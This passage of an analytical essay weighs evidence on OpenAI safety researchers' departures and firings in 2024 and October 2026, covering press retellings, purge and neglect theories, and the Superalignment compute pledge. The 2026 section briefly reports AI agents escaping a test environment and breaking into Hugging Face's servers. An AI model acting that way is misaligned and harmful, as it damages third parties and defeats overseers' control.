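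People also had reasons besides the contract to stay quiet. A former employee who had signed, and who later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, commented on the same post that they had never worried about the financial penalties. Ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over researchers and their colleagues, and the wish to remain a neutral expert all seemed more important to this person, and these would have remained without the non-disparagement clause.

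The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, but its list was incomplete and most of the names could not be checked. Of the five who left in early 2024, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner refused to sign. O'Keefe was not bound, either because he didn't sign or because OpenAI never offered him the agreement. It is not publicly known whether Izmailov signed.

It is also unclear whether Saunders signed, though the dates are some evidence that he did. If the 60-day limit applied to him, it ran out in mid-April, about three weeks before he posted "No comment". By then he would normally have either signed or risked his equity. He explained his resignation in public only after OpenAI began releasing former staff, as one would expect if he had signed. But he might also have refused, and needed time to decide what he could say without breaking his other confidentiality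 obligations.

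## How did the press and online commentators interpret the departures?

In April 2024, reporters linked the two firings to the board crisis. After Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May, reporters and forum users began to describe all the exits as one exodus of safety staff. Their two main explanations were that Altman was getting rid of his opponents and that OpenAI was neglecting safety. There is decent evidence that OpenAI gave its long-term safety work far less than its promises had led people to expect, but much weaker evidence of a purge.

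### April 2024: the firings and the board crisis

The Information made the connection in its headline, which said the fired researchers included an "Ally of Sutskever". A website's repost, *Turbulence at OpenAI*, is presented as the whole article, and its first two paragraphs match the original word for word. In the repost's later paragraphs, the reporters wrote that OpenAI's staff had disagreed about whether the company was developing AI safely enough, and that Aschenbrenner had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI very seriously. Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, had similar ties.

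None of this shows that Aschenbrenner helped to remove Altman. The article called him one of the faces of the team Sutskever had formed, which may be all that "ally" meant. His association with Sutskever was the only evidence that OpenAI had fired him for being on the losing side, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion.

The Decoder wrote that the firings came "after an internal power struggle". It also asked whether the leak concerned Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project on AI reasoning. According to McKay, the rumour was that OpenAI had built a model that could solve unfamiliar mathematical problems, and that worries about this had led to the attempt to remove Altman.

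Little evidence supported the Q* theory, which neatly linked the leak to the board crisis. The Decoder argued that Q* was OpenAI's only major recent leak, but a company can fire someone over a leak that never becomes public. Aschenbrenner's later account of the brainstorming document makes the theory unlikely in his case, and there is no evidence either way in Izmailov's.

Some outlets were more careful. Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, attributed the story to The Information's single source and said OpenAI had not immediately responded to questions.

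### May 2024: one exodus

On 15 May, the day after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Hetzner wrote in Fortune that the departures raised the question of whether the safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". He listed Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Saunders alongside the two leaders, and included a sarcastic post by the writer Rutger Bregman about "an exodus of safety researchers". Gizmodo started a running list of safety advocates who had left since Altman's dismissal. Wired also listed the earlier exits in its report on the end of the Superalignment team.

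The exits were worth looking at together, especially since hardly anyone had noticed Saunders's resignation when it happened, but "exodus" wrongly suggests that people left for the same reason. The list included resignations over trust, two dismissals and O'Keefe's move to a legal research institute. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. Departing cofounders tend to be polite, so his statement is only weak evidence that he was content, but it isn't evidence of a protest.

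Since the board crisis, people online had been asking "What did Ilya see?", speculating that Sutskever had come across an alarming breakthrough. In May, some commentators preferred more mundane explanations. John David Pressman reasoned that Leike would have broken any confidentiality agreement if he had known of an imminent catastrophe, and guessed that OpenAI had stopped taking basic research seriously. Arthur Breitman thought the most likely cause was a change of priorities that left safety teams without staff or chips. He had low confidence in this explanation but considered it close to the best guess an outsider could make.

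Leike's explanation on 17 May supported the more mundane interpretation. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarised Leike's complaint as a lack of resources for the Superalignment team and too little say over the company's work. This is good evidence of why Leike left, but weaker evidence about the people who had left weeks or months earlier, most of whom had not yet said much.

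### Did OpenAI purge Altman's opponents?

The most concrete evidence for a purge came from the employee letter. Gizmodo checked a copy that The New York Times had obtained and could not find Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo or O'Keefe among the signatures. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had also left OpenAI, was missing too.

The copy had 702 signatures, while the final letter had 738 from about 770 employees. About 68 employees were therefore missing from the copy, and 36 of them signed later. Without other information, someone missing from the copy is slightly more likely than not to have signed in the end. Gizmodo acknowledged that the people it named might have done so.

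Still, the pattern is probably not a coincidence. Only about 9% of OpenAI's employees were missing from the copy, but four of the five people who left in early 2024 were. (Gizmodo did not list Izmailov as missing.) Safety and governance staff who later left seem to have been slower or less willing to sign than their colleagues. Gizmodo did not report how many of the safety staff who stayed were also missing. If most of them were, the missing names would show that safety staff in general had doubts about the letter, and would be little help in predicting who would leave.

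Whether employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return is also a poor measure of their loyalty. Sutskever signed it after voting to dismiss Altman. Aschenbrenner says he did not sign, though he thought the board should probably resign. Transformer wrote that many of the few employees who did not sign had since left, but it gave no names or numbers.

Three of the five resigned, which is a larger problem for the claim that Altman targeted those who had opposed him. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started considering leaving before the board crisis, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". It felt to him as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then, though he admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. He also said that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". That could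 certainly drive people out, but it is a different claim from Altman targeting his opponents.

Disputes over safety at OpenAI also began long before the board crisis. Gizmodo noted that they led Dario and Daniela Amodei to start Anthropic with nine other former OpenAI staff in 2021, more than two years before the board dismissed Altman.

The best evidence for a purge is Aschenbrenner's claim that a company lawyer asked him about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the crisis. If that's true, OpenAI cared which side he had been on. But this is only his own account of his dismissal, and it can't explain why Saunders, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe resigned.

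### Was OpenAI neglecting safety?

The argument that OpenAI neglected the Superalignment team starts with the compute the company had promised it. Kahn's sources said the team never came close to receiving that compute. Quartz repeated the story and added that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment, but its article relied on the same anonymous sources, so it doesn't count as confirmation.

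According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. This figure is more precise and agrees with Kahn's report, though the two reports may share some sources.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on when it was due to provide the compute, which the team never learned. A share of 1–2% is too low even if the team was due only 5% a year. It would be consistent only with a schedule that left most of the compute to the end, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

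OpenAI did not make the pledge to one team, so it could still literally keep it if other teams used the rest of the compute on aligning superintelligence by July 2027. Either way, people who joined the Superalignment team expecting a fifth of the company's compute had good reason to feel misled.

However, this doesn't explain why the five left. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe were not on the Superalignment team. Saunders was, but he did not tell the Senate that a shortage of chips had made him resign.

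The other main piece of evidence is an estimate Kokotajlo gave Goldman in August 2024, that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. The number of named departures roughly matches this fall of about 14. Goldman lists ten people who left from May onwards, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, and the five from early 2024 bring the total to 15.

Only about a third of the losses in the estimate came between February and April. Most of the people it counts left after the Superalignment team's leaders had resigned, when they had new reasons to go. Some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so some of the team's research continued after the team ended.

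Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but said he could not speak for everyone. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

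### The company's defence and the ordinary explanations

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. OpenAI had set up a new safety and security committee in May and had just appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. In the remarks Goldman quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or explain why so many people had left.

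The disagreement is partly about what counts as safety, since OpenAI still employed many people who worked on the safety of its existing products. Goldman cites AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought AGI was decades away and the concern about it overhyped. If they were right, a company could halve its AGI safety staff without being reckless. But it is hard to defend OpenAI this way, because the company had said in July 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

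If 15% of a group of 30 people left in an ordinary year, you would expect about one departure in ten weeks. Three people resigned between mid-February and the end of April. That is more than expected, but with numbers this small it could be chance, particularly since O'Keefe may not have belonged to the group. The fall from 30 to 16 in well under a year is much harder to attribute to chance. The same proportional loss at a company of 770 would be about 360 people.

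An ordinary concern for secrecy could also explain the firings. OpenAI was competing with Google and Anthropic, and a recent sale of employee shares had valued it at $86 billion. Any company in that position might fire employees who shared its secrets, whatever those employees thought about safety or Altman. This is essentially OpenAI's account, and nothing in The Information's report contradicts it.

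### Where retellings went beyond the evidence

Gizmodo, citing The Information, reported that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked information to journalists. The Information's article, as reposted in *Turbulence at OpenAI*, does not mention journalists or any other recipient. Unless the repost left something out, Gizmodo got this wrong, perhaps because "leaking" often means talking to the press.

The website's introduction to the repost adds an error, saying that the two men allegedly leaked confidential information to the board of directors. The article itself does not say this. The claim happens to resemble Aschenbrenner's later account of his security memo, but the memo was not the alleged leak, and he has never connected it with Izmailov.

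Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* and McKay both cite The Information for the claim that an internal investigation preceded the firings, but the reposted text mentions only the investigation into Altman. McKay also changed "an ally" of Sutskever to "a close ally".

After Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June interview, some outlets confused his two documents. NDTV wrote that OpenAI had explicitly told him he was fired for leaking the brainstorming document. In the interview, he said OpenAI had explicitly told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. NDTV's version omits the most contentious part of his story, the claim that he lost his job because he went to the board. Transformer distinguished between the two documents.

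Gizmodo also wrote that safety concerns had reportedly led the board to dismiss Altman, although WilmerHale's investigation had found two months earlier that they were not the reason. Readers who believed Gizmodo would naturally see the later departures as a continuation of the same dispute.

### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three more people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

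Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a later account of the Journal's reporting, gives more detail. OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about its Astra model, whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. The security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model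 designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for the article and wrote that they did not know who was. Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

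OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not publicly say which information each researcher had mishandled.

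In a post that Forlini quotes, Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She named nobody in that passage, but Free Press Journal directly compared the three with Aschenbrenner.

Politicians and commentators took sides before the facts were clear, much as they had in 2024. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe now works, was more cautious. In a post quoted by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, he explained that the law protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not when they go to the press or to private outsiders, such as a safety organisation.

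If the same rule applied in 2024, it would treat Aschenbrenner's two documents differently. He sent the security memo to members of OpenAI's board, which is an internal disclosure, and the brainstorming document to outside researchers. It would then matter which document got him fired. However, Bullock was not writing about Aschenbrenner, and a memo about weak security might not count as whistleblowing.

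In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information and denied that their views on safety were the reason. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all said their dealings with outside researchers were normal at the time, and Aschenbrenner and Balesni said they had removed sensitive details first.

The public learned about the 2024 firings from one anonymous source and heard Aschenbrenner's side almost two months later. In 2026, OpenAI defended its decision publicly, and the three researchers it had fired answered within about a week. Korbak's job included talking to an outside organisation, while Aschenbrenner never claimed that sharing his document was part of his job. The charge against Wang involved an email account. There was also no recent attempt to remove Altman that anyone could connect with the 2026 firings.

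The later case of Korbak, Wang and Balesni doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner's document contained confidential information or whether OpenAI punished him for going to the board. Both are possible whether the three broke the rules or OpenAI treated them unfairly.
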